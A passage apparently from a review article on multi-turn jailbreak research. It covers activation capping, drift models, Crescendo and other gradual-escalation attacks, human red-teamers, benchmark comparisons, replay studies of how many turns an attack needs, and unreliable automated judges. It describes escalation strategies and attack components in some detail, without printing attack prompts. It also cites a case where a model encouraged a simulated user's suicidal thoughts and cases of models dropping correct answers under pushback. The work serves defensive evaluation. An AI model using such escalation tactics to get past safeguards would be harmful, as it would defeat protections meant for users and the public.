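The vector v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it. If the position is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to τ. This is one-way feedback control on the developer's side.

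Across 1,100 role-based attacks, capping with τ at the 25th percentile of recorded positions reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall noticeably. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by their results on these tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well capping works. They report capping results only for Qwen and Llama.

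They also replayed conversations that had gone badly, such as one in which Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model recognized the user's distress and suggested talking to other people. The replay used the original user messages, so it was a scripted sequence. A real user would have responded to the new replies, perhaps by pushing harder.

### Drift with an equilibrium

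If each reply built on the deviations of the last one, small errors would add up and a long conversation would get steadily worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead. They measure the drift Dₜ at turn t as the divergence between the tested model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which serves as a reference for staying on task. Their model of how it changes is

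Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here gₜ is the systematic change, ηₜ is bounded noise and δₜ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium D\* is the level at which the expected change is zero. If the systematic part always pulls the drift back by some fraction, then

|Dₜ − D\*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D\*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ lies between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term fades as the conversation goes on, leaving only a limited distance from the equilibrium. As written, the bound fails when reminders are stronger than the noise, because the right side eventually becomes negative and a distance can't be.

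In one experiment, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made increasingly contradictory requests. Dongre and colleagues fitted the line Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ and estimated the equilibrium as −a/b. The quantity 1 + b is the share of one turn's deviation that carries over to the next:

| Model | Reminders | b | Carryover, 1 + b | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
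| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force, but chance alone could also produce them. If each turn's drift were an independent draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and b would be −1. Both slopes for the 70B model are almost exactly −1. The slope for the 8B model with reminders is so steep that it implies swings that grow every turn, which would make any equilibrium unstable. These estimates are bound to be rough because an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes.

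The data do support the simpler claim that drift didn't build up. Reminders had a less consistent effect on the equilibrium, lowering it for the 8B model but raising it slightly for the 70B model. They worked better in simulated customer-service conversations, where the tested models played the customers and received reminders at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12% for three models, and a judge's alignment score rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. This was open-loop control, because the reminders came at fixed turns regardless of what the model had written. A controller that intervened only when the model strayed might need fewer reminders.

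### How far the path matters

The drift and Assistant Axis results suggest that a model's earlier replies have little effect on its later ones, but Jordan's experiment found a large effect. With an identical final request, Claude Opus 5's compliance ranged from 10.8% to 65.8% depending on the one exchange that came before it. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Position on the axis and divergence from a reference describe the general character of a reply, which depends largely on the latest message. Jordan measured compliance, and only on requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Many of these were borderline for that model, so a small influence can change the answer.

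The shape of a conversation's whole path adds a modest amount of information about whether an attack will succeed. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented 7,525 escalating attacks as paths through a space that positions text by meaning, then trained classifiers to predict which attacks would succeed. The classifiers scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but almost all of this came from conversation length, because failed attacks ran to the turn limit and successful ones stopped early. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

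The conversation's path therefore matters most when a model could go either way, when it can matter more than the wording of the final request. Much of its influence may come from the user's earlier messages, which a single prompt can include. None of these experiments kept the user's messages fixed while swapping one natural reply for another, so the separate effect of the model's own words is uncertain. The direction of the effect matters as much to a controller as its size. After a refusal, asking for less in the same chat would have been a good choice with Claude Opus 5 on Jordan's opinion questions, but starting again would have been better with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

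## Gradual-escalation attacks

If one earlier exchange can make a model more likely to grant a borderline request, an attacker can try using earlier exchanges to get a forbidden one granted. A gradual-escalation attack starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden request by asking for slightly more each time. The attacker reads each reply before deciding how much to ask for next.

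Gradual-escalation attacks are the best-known evidence that conversations can steer a model further than single prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how the two were compared. A fair test uses the same requests and the same judge for both, and the single-prompt attacker puts in as much effort as the conversational one.

### Crescendo and its rivals in 2024

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the most famous attack of this kind. The researchers first ran it by hand in ordinary chat windows, with at most four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually went back and edited the message, so the refusal didn't stay in the context. They tried ten forbidden tasks on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of the 69, a filter blocked the finished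 text, and they confirmed the success through an interface without the filter.

They then automated the attack, with GPT-4 choosing the messages. This controller had access to the target's replies and to a judge's verdict on each one. A run lasted up to ten rounds, and each of 50 harmful requests got ten separate runs. Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other attacks:

| Attack | Type of controller | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any run |
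|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Adaptive conversation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | Search across separate chats | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | One very long prompt | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction | Scripted sequence | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | Adaptive conversation | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 was 16 to 34 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives it as "29-61%", which is the lead divided by Crescendo's own success rate.

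Crescendo's lead over the next-best attack shrank when retries were allowed. On GPT-4, it led by 16 percentage points in an average run, but by 12 when one success in ten runs was enough. On Gemini Pro, the lead fell from 40 points to 8. An attacker who needs the output only once would therefore have gained less from using Crescendo than one who needs it to work consistently, especially on Gemini Pro.

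The comparison didn't equalise effort. Ten runs of the many-shot attack take ten calls to the target model, while ten runs of Crescendo can take a hundred. But the many-shot attack may have used more tokens, because each of its prompts contained 100 examples and ran to roughly 25,000 tokens. Russinovich and colleagues also had to rebuild that attack from its published description, using substitute examples, and their version may have been weaker than the original.

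Chain of Attack also adapts to the target's replies within one chat, but it had the lowest success rate of the five attacks. It ran with its own default settings rather than ten times like the others, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, its result shows that holding a conversation doesn't guarantee beating a single prompt. Crescendo was a strong attack in 2024, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of its strength came from the conversation rather than from other features of its design.

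### Human testers with half an hour each

Later that year, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced professional testers attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other researchers had further trained each version in a different way to resist attacks. The testers used a chat window, where they could choose between three temperature settings but couldn't edit the model's replies or inspect its probabilities. They could send as many messages as they liked within 30 minutes. Up to three testers worked on each request, each starting from scratch, and an attack counted as successful only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful.

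For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks that each ended in a single prompt, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. Over 240 harmful requests, the testers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on three of the defended models. On the fourth, a closed model called CYGNET, the testers succeeded with 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues didn't rerun those automated attacks, so the two figures come from different set-ups.

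The testers took more than one turn in 91.6% of their successes. This doesn't show that the conversation was necessary, because nobody asked them to try without one. They were used to working over several turns and had no reason to stop at the first. The comparison also changed two things at once, replacing programs with people and single prompts with conversations. A skilled person who spent half an hour sending single prompts in fresh chats might have beaten the six programs too.

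The testers and the programs also made unequal efforts, which were measured in different units. The testers' successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the model, while the programs had limits on their computing steps. Two of the programs could use the target's internal parameters, which the testers could not. In a separate test on a model that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology, the testers recovered answers to 25.6 percentage points more of the questions than all six programs combined. The testers had 240 hours for 43 questions, or more than five hours per question.

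Li and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison and suggest restricting testers to one turn or condensing the conversations into single prompts. In M2S, Ha and colleagues condensed the conversations, and the single prompts did about as well as the same testers' messages sent turn by turn.

The study's most useful finding for developers is that a low success rate for automated single prompts was a poor guide to how well a model would resist a person in conversation. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defended models, but the human testers broke it more often. The finding holds even if the comparison between human and automated attacks was unfair.

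### The same requests in one turn and in several

*MultiBreak* comes closer to a matched comparison because it tests the same harmful requests both as single prompts and as conversations. The conversations had two to six turns, and their advantage in attack success rate grew with the number of turns. The advantage was largest in the subject areas where single prompts did worst. Six-turn conversations raised the success rate there by up to 44.8 percentage points.

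That maximum exaggerates the usual benefit. Some of the five subject areas with the lowest single-prompt scores will have scored low by chance, so almost any other method will appear to improve on them. The comparison also favoured the conversations because the benchmark kept a sequence of messages only if it had already succeeded often enough against a group of test models, and it did not filter the single prompts this way.

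The benchmark's conversations are also scripted, so they can't measure how much it helps to read the model's replies. If the advantage is real, it comes from spreading a request over several messages.

The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, MultiBreak's conversations had a success rate of 83.3% according to Llama Guard but 26.6% according to a judge based on GPT-4o-mini. This 56.7-point difference between judges is larger than a 44.8-point difference between two methods. On a sample of the model's replies, human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge only 13% of the time, but Llama Guard also labelled 60% of the harmless replies as harmful.

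### Crescendo against newer models

More than two years after its publication, Crescendo still works on many models but rarely on the best protected ones. In tests published in October 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, ran it once per request on two standard collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Target model | AdvBench, 520 requests | HarmBench, 159 requests |
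|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The differences probably depend more on how much a developer invests in safety training than on a model's age. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, was far more vulnerable than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025. Crescendo has been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to prepare their models for it.

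The fall from 56.2% on GPT-4 to 3.3% on GPT-6 Astra is not an exact measure of progress. The two studies used different judges, the later one used a larger set of requests, and they counted success differently. Russinovich and colleagues counted a run if any reply in it succeeded, while the table above counts only the last reply. When Feng and colleagues counted success in any of the first ten replies on HarmBench, Crescendo's success rates rose by 2.5 to 8.2 points on the five models they tested this way, which is far too little to account for the fall.

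The table also reports only one attempt per request. By the retry formula, ten attempts would raise a rate of 3.8% to at most 32%.

The low Crescendo figures show that GPT-6 Astra withstands one well-known attack, but not that it resists conversational attacks in general. Feng and colleagues also tested attackers they had trained specifically against GPT-6 Astra, and the best of these succeeded on 61.0% of the AdvBench requests and 38.4% of the HarmBench requests in a single attempt.

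### What developers measure before release

AI companies now test long conversations themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards something harmful. The company tests each model without a system prompt, as a developer might use it, and with the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai.

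The results on child safety show the largest contrast for which the document gives exact figures. The table lists the share of single replies that didn't help with a harmful request, and the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout:

| Model | One message, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | One message, claude.ai | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
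| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% | 99.89% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 98% |

Without a system prompt, all four models did 12 to 16 points worse in conversations than on single prompts. The conversation may not have caused the whole difference, because the two tests use different scenarios and grading rules, and a conversation offers many chances to fail. If each of a model's replies had a 98.3% chance of being appropriate, independent of the other replies and no matter how late it came, the model would get through only 84% of ten-reply conversations without a lapse.

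But Anthropic's reviewers found problems that can arise only over several turns. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. In the tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more likely than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona after the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic concludes that the model needs to get better at sustaining its judgments over a long conversation.

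The claude.ai instructions removed nearly all of the difference on child safety, raising Claude Fable 5.1's score in conversations from 84% to 100%. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, and only the starting context changed. Whether gradual escalation can produce a given output therefore depends on the product as well as the model, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

Products also add filters and other safeguards around the model. With safeguards in place, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan held conversations with Fable 5.1 about 200 cybersecurity queries, half harmful and half dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful uses). It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones.

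OpenAI has published less about the effect of the number of turns. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", based on offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. In an account of the steps that led to Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't separate single prompts from conversations, so they can't show whether extra turns still help an attacker.

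### How much of the conversation an attack needs

All of these studies compare one group of attacks with another, and the groups differ in more than the number of turns. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing successful attacks with shortened versions of the same attacks. They removed messages from the beginning of an attack and sent the rest, word for word, in a new chat. The target model wrote new replies, and a judge scored the result. This test discards the early material, whereas M2S keeps it by rewriting the whole conversation as one prompt.

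Suppose that an attack consists of the messages q₁, …, qⱼ and that the reply at turn j received the score vⱼ. Let ṽₖ be the score that a replay reaches with only the last k messages. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score:

H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ vⱼ − ε }

Here ε is the loss in score the researchers will accept. If H = 2, the attacker's last two messages were enough to recover the score. If no replay recovers it, even with all j messages, the horizon is undefined. The ratio H/j allows comparisons between attacks of different lengths, and a ratio of 1 means the replay needed every message.

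Wei and colleagues applied this to two automated attacks of up to five turns, X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B and TROJail against Llama-3.1-8B. For successful attacks of two turns, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so one can work out the share f that needed just the last message:

0.5f + 1 × (1 − f) = 0.73, which gives f = 54%

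The same calculation gives 64% for TROJail. So in more than half of these attacks, the last message already worked as a single prompt. For longer attacks, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger sample of 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it was 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five.

#### Finding an attack and repeating it

An early turn can be essential for finding an attack but unnecessary for repeating it. The attacker writes the last message after reading the earlier replies, so its wording can draw on anything those replies revealed about the target. That message may then work without the earlier turns because it already incorporates what the attacker learned from them.

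The later messages often didn't depend on the target's original replies either. In each replay, the target wrote new replies after losing part of the context, and the attack still worked.

The replays don't prove that the attacker needed the early turns to find the later messages. It might have written the same last message at the start if told to skip the preliminaries. Testing this would require withholding the replies from an attacker and checking whether it still found messages that work.

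#### Why "half the messages" is an uncertain figure

Luck may have affected the ratios. If the target model samples its replies, a short replay that would usually work may fail, and the success is then attributed to a longer one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the replays would give more robust estimates.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every replay has a 20% chance of recovering the score, however many messages it contains, and that the average leaves out attacks with an undefined horizon. The average ratio would then be 0.72 for two-turn attacks and 0.51 for five-turn attacks, almost exactly what Wei and colleagues found for X-Teaming. Yet in this example the last message alone works as often as the full conversation, so the early messages make no difference.

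The example shows that an average of one half doesn't mean that attacks need half their messages, but it is probably too extreme. It implies that 64% of two-turn attacks would fail in every replay, including the complete one, which seems high for attacks that had just succeeded. A short replay can also succeed once by luck when it would usually fail. The 54% of two-turn attacks that needed only their last message could be attacks that nearly always work in shortened form, or they could be the ones that happened to succeed from a larger group whose shortened forms work about half the time.

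### Attacks that could not be shortened

In the remaining two-turn attacks with a defined horizon, 46% for X-Teaming and 36% for TROJail, only the replay with both messages recovered the score. In some of these, the shorter replay may have failed by chance. In others, the last message may have depended on something in the attacker's first message or in the model's reply to it. The test can't distinguish between these two because removing the first message also removes the reply. If the attack needed only the attacker's own words, a single prompt could include them, but if it needed the model's reply, the attacker would have to hold the conversation or paste in a transcript, which some models treat differently from replies they generated themselves.

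Russinovich and colleagues found that a Crescendo attack can depend on its first message even when the attacker already knows which messages work. They took a three-message conversation that led Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured the probability that the model's last reply would begin by agreeing. The probability was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first.

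The wording of the last message mattered just as much. When Russinovich and colleagues changed it slightly and kept both earlier turns, the probability fell below 1%. This is only one example on an old model, and the first word of a reply is a rough measure of compliance. But it suggests why some attacks are hard to shorten. Many of Crescendo's messages refer to what the model has just written and make little sense on their own. Wei and colleagues didn't test Crescendo, and its effective horizon may well be longer than those of the attacks they tested.

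Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't prove that an output is reachable only through conversation. Wei and colleagues removed messages from the beginning and left the others unchanged, so they tested only a few of the possible shorter attacks. An attacker who rewrote the last message to make sense without the earlier ones might still get the same result with a single prompt.

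## Adaptive and scripted attackers under equal budgets

Shortening a finished attack shows how few messages are needed to reproduce it, but not how much the attacker gained from the target model's replies while writing those messages. Measuring that gain requires comparing an attacker that reads the replies with one that doesn't, using the same number of tries and the same definition of success for both. Few published comparisons meet both conditions. The attacker that reads replies often gets more tries or is scored by a more lenient judge.

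### Five attackers on the same terms

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five published attacks under the same limits. Each attack tried 159 harmful requests from HarmBench on four targets: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. The attackers' only information about a target was the text of its replies.

Crescendo and X-Teaming generate each message from the conversation so far. Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and FITD ("foot in the door") generate a whole series of messages beforehand, then reword or resend a message if it gets a poor reply. Because these three still react to the target's replies, none of them is strictly scripted.

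Zhang and colleagues gave each attack two budgets. The abundant budget kept the attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 interactions, each consisting of one message to the target and its reply. The limited budget allowed at most 10 interactions and three retries per message, and the attacker couldn't start over after a failure. The researchers also counted successes in two ways, using either the attack's own judge or the unanimous agreement of three judges. Averaged over the four targets, the success rates were:

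| Attack | When it writes its messages | Own judge, up to 50 | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | During the chat | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| X-Teaming | During the chat | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Chain of Attack | Beforehand | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| FITD | Beforehand | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
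| ActorBreaker | Beforehand | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

Crescendo and X-Teaming lead in the last column of results, which controls both the budget and the judge. A reader who looked only at the first column, where Chain of Attack and FITD lead, would conclude that planning ahead works best.

Most of that reversal comes from requiring three judges to agree, which moved both of the attacks that write their messages during the chat above all three that plan ahead. Cutting the budget changed the order only among attacks of the same kind. For example, X-Teaming led Crescendo with 50 interactions but trailed it with 10, whichever way the successes were counted.

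The budget still had a large effect on some attacks. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, which normally start again with a different approach when they fail, weakened the most when they were not allowed to restart. Crescendo was almost unaffected. Part of the advantage reported in the original papers therefore came from making more attempts.

FITD's measured success depended most on its own judge. On GPT-4o, its success rate with 50 interactions fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. In the limited setting, even Chain of Attack's judge, which is also lenient, accepted less than half as many of FITD's results as FITD's judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for a particular attack tend to overrate it.

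Requiring all three judges to agree can miss real successes. If each judge recognised 90% of them and the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would agree on only 73%. The last column is therefore better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often the targets complied. Small differences in it may also be due to chance. With 159 requests, a success rate near 50% on one target has a margin of error of about eight points, so Crescendo's average lead of three points over X-Teaming is weak evidence that it is the better attack.

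### What each part of an attack contributes

Zhang and colleagues also divided the attacks into prompt generation, which writes the next message; refinement, which rewords a message that failed; and flow control, which determines whether to continue, retry, go back or stop. Starting with Crescendo, they replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another attack, keeping the budget and the judges fixed.

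Replacing prompt generation substantially lowered the success rate. Changing refinement and flow control made less difference, although good versions of both could raise the rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt generation accounts for most of the variation between attacks and that the other two parts provide moderate gains.

"Moderate" may be an understatement. In a larger test on 21 target models, the researchers compared three attackers that had some parts in common. The most successful had an average success rate of 71.0%. A second attacker generated prompts in the same way but used different refinement and flow control, and it averaged 55.5%, about 16 points lower. The third used the same refinement and flow control as the first but planned and wrote its messages differently, and it averaged 50.7%, about 20 points lower. Because refinement and flow control were changed together,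 the test can't separate their contributions.

The effect of each part of an attack depends on the target model, so these averages hide large differences. The same change to refinement and flow control raised the success rate by 37 points on Qwen 3.5 Flash but lowered it by 6 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Refinement and flow control both respond to the target's latest reply, so the 16-point difference between them suggests that how an attacker uses the replies matters. All three attackers in this test read the replies, so the test doesn't show how an attacker without feedback would perform. It might do much worse than either of these two, or nearly as well.

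Another test shows how extra attempts can hide a difference between attackers. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of generating prompts, keeping refinement and flow control the same. They repeated whole attacks up to 15 times, dropping each request once it had succeeded. One method reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The other improved more slowly but eventually caught up, so comparing them only after 15 runs would have shown little difference.

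### Messages planned ahead and messages written during the chat

With three judges and at most 10 interactions, Crescendo and X-Teaming each beat all three planned attacks on every target. The smallest lead was 4.4 points, for X-Teaming over Chain of Attack on Llama-3-8B. On GPT-4o, Crescendo was 22.6 points ahead of Chain of Attack.

Zhang and colleagues call generation "online" when the attacker writes each message during the chat and "offline" when it plans them all beforehand. They say the online attackers' better results "may reflect" better use of the target's replies. They are right to be cautious, because two other influences could have widened or narrowed the gap.

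The planned attacks also use feedback, since they reword messages and retry after bad replies. In the earlier example with two types of first reply, a controller that tried the other follow-up only after a failure did about as well as one that read the first reply. If real attacks are similar, the planned attacks may already get much of the benefit of feedback, and the gap between them and the adaptive attacks would understate that benefit.

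However, Crescendo and X-Teaming may simply write better messages. Their prompt generation differs from that of the planned attacks in strategy and style as well as timing, so replacing one with the other changes all three. Isolating the effect of reading the replies would require testing the same message writer with and without them. The experiment shows that the attackers that write during the chat did better on equal terms, but not how much worse they would have done without the replies.

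### Tests that learn from the target

Attackers can also learn from a target before the conversation that counts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, studied this with three kinds of failure, two of which have nothing to do with harmful content:

- retracting a correct answer when the user wrongly objects to it
- ignoring a preference that the user mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction
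- complying with a harmful request

They divide methods by how the controller learns about the target, and their use of "online" and "offline" differs from that of Zhang and colleagues:

| Term used by Huang and colleagues | What the controller learns from | Equivalent in control terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Nothing from this target | A script, or a single prompt |
| Offline, with training | The target's replies to an existing collection of messages | Studying the system before trying to steer it |
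| Offline, without training | The replies so far in the current chat | An adaptive conversation |
| Online | The results of its own earlier messages to the target | A search across separate chats |

A language model that is merely told to read the replies before writing its next message is therefore "online" for Zhang and colleagues but "offline" for Huang and colleagues. When Huang and colleagues report that online methods do best, they mean that practising on the target helps, not that reading replies within a chat beats ignoring them.

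The two ideas overlap in their experiments. One version of the online controller wrote a single message, and another wrote two, reading the target's reply in between. For harmful requests, the one-message version sent a single prompt in a fresh chat. For the other two failures, it continued an existing conversation, so it could also respond to earlier replies.

The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over these targets, the success rates were:

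| Controller | Retracts a correct answer | Ignores a preference | Complies with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests from existing benchmarks | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Small language model without practice | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Trained on an existing collection | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Practised on the target, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Practised on the target, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

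Huang and colleagues report averages of 45%, 19% and 77% for online methods. These match the results if one takes the better of the one-message and two-message versions for each target, which is why 45% is higher than either version's average in the table.

The attackers in the second, fourth and fifth rows all started from small models of the same family, but practice raised the success rate for making a target retract a correct answer from about 2% to about 40%. This practice took a few thousand queries to the target. Fixed tests need no practice, so comparing them with these attackers is not a comparison under equal budgets. If practice took 3,000 queries, it would add 30 queries per test in a set of 100, but less than one per test in a set of 10,000.

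#### Old tests on newer models

The fixed tests for retracting a correct answer, which came from a benchmark released in February 2024, succeeded 20.6% of the time on Mistral 7B v0.3 but 0% to 1.4% of the time on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. The controllers that had practised still succeeded 18% to 52% of the time on those four models. A low score on an old test can therefore mean that a model no longer makes a mistake in response to familiar messages but still makes it in response to others.

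Fixed tests were more successful at finding ignored preferences. On three of the five targets, including Qwen3-8B, they succeeded 35% to 40% of the time and did better than the controllers that had practised. On the two largest Qwen3 models, they succeeded 5% of the time. This part of the benchmark had 20 cases, so each case changed the success rate by five percentage points. The claim that newer models make fixed tests obsolete holds for the other failure, but not clearly for ignored preferences.

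#### One message or two

A second message helped against all five targets when the aim was to make them ignore a preference, and against three of the five when the aim was to make them retract an answer. For harmful requests, it helped only against Mistral, by less than a percentage point. On Qwen3-14B, the one-message version succeeded 96.0% of the time and the two-message version 30.1%.

In principle, a controller that can send two messages should never do worse than one limited to a single message, provided that it can stop after the first, but it has to learn how to use both. Huang and colleagues suggest that with more messages it is harder to determine during training which one led to a success, and that their controllers started out favouring direct approaches. When they compared one, two and three messages on one target, the success rate fell with each added message. Good adaptive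 rules were harder to find in this case than good single prompts.

They also report that the two-message version always found additional failures in later turns. This is a good reason to include conversations when testing a model, even when their average success rate is lower. It is weaker evidence that reading replies helps, because the second message also gives the attacker another attempt.

The controllers that practised mostly settled on one kind of message for each target. On the task of getting a target to retract an answer, practising on a single test case was enough to reach an average success rate of about 30% across all 73 cases. So each target had a weakness that hardly depended on the case, and the controller mainly had to find it. After that, it could send much the same message each time and would have had less reason to read the reply. This resembles the situation in which a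 model's type is fixed but unknown, and feedback is most valuable while the controller is still identifying it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar targets

If practice against a target can replace reading its replies, a scripted attacker should do well on a target it knows and worse on one it doesn't. Feng and colleagues compared the best scripted attacker in their tests with one that read each reply, after training both against Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, the scripted attacker succeeded on 79.0% of the AdvBench requests and the reply-reading one on 77.5%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was new to both, the rates were 54.8% and 76.0%. This fits the theory, in which a script can match feedback only if the controller knows how the system will respond. However, the two attackers were based on different language models and learned from different judges. A version of the reply-reading attacker based on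 a smaller model succeeded on 73.7% of requests against Llama and 58.1% against DeepSeek, where it led the scripted attacker by about three points.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) found a similarly small difference when the target was an agent that could use software tools. Success rates during training peaked at 73.1% for single-turn attacks and 77.4% for attacks of up to three turns.

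### How a judge inside the loop inflates success

Many attackers that read replies also consult a judge during the conversation, and stop as soon as it labels a reply harmful. Each additional reply is another chance for the judge to mislabel a harmless reply as harmful, which would count as a success for the attacker.

Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies and that its mistakes are independent. By the retry formula, an attacker that never obtains a harmful reply would still be credited with a success 18% of the time after 10 replies and 64% of the time after 50, the two limits that Zhang and colleagues used. A scripted attacker judged only on the last reply would be credited 2% of the time. Reading replies would therefore appear to raise the success rate by 16 or 62 percentage points, even though neither attacker had succeeded. The real effect should be smaller, because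 a judge that is right about one refusal will usually be right about a similar one, so its mistakes are probably not independent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes two ways an attack can unintentionally exploit a judge's mistakes. When an attack samples many replies, the judge wrongly counts some as successes by chance. When an attack uses the judge's scores to improve its messages, it may end up eliciting replies that the judge overrates. The paper compares four automated judges with human verdicts from a set of 6,642 labelled replies and finds that the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

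The people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the easy refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges are close to useless on ordinary replies. But the flagged replies are the ones that matter for a reported success rate, because an attacker gets credit only for replies that a judge accepts.

A judge may also give the same reply a different score the second time. Feng and colleagues took conversations that had ended because the attack's judge scored a reply as a success, then had the same judge score that reply again. The second score was high enough to stop the attack in 92.0% of cases for X-Teaming and 82.8% for Crescendo. In 71% of the Crescendo reversals, the score fell from at least 80 out of 100 to zero.

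Scoring an attack with a different judge from the one used to run it is a stricter check. Two other attacks stopped when one judge accepted a reply, and a second judge accepted only 61.6% and 51.6% of those replies. Some of this disagreement may be because the second judge had a higher standard, so these figures don't measure the share of false successes, but they show how much a result can depend on using the same judge to run and score an attack.

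Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring the final results with a larger model than the one used in training. When they checked its verdicts by hand, 90% of the successes it reported for harmful requests were correct, as were 94% of those for ignored preferences. Nellessen and Kachman counted successes without a judge, by checking whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call.

#### Knowing when to stop

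An attacker also benefits from having a judge, or from being able to recognise success itself, because it can stop once it has succeeded. Feng and colleagues score only the last reply in a conversation, so an attacker that carries on after succeeding may lose that success. Their scripted attacker always sent all seven of its messages, and in about 20% of the HarmBench conversations in which it had succeeded at some point, the last reply did not count as a success. The figure was about 8% for the reply-reading attacker, which could stop early.

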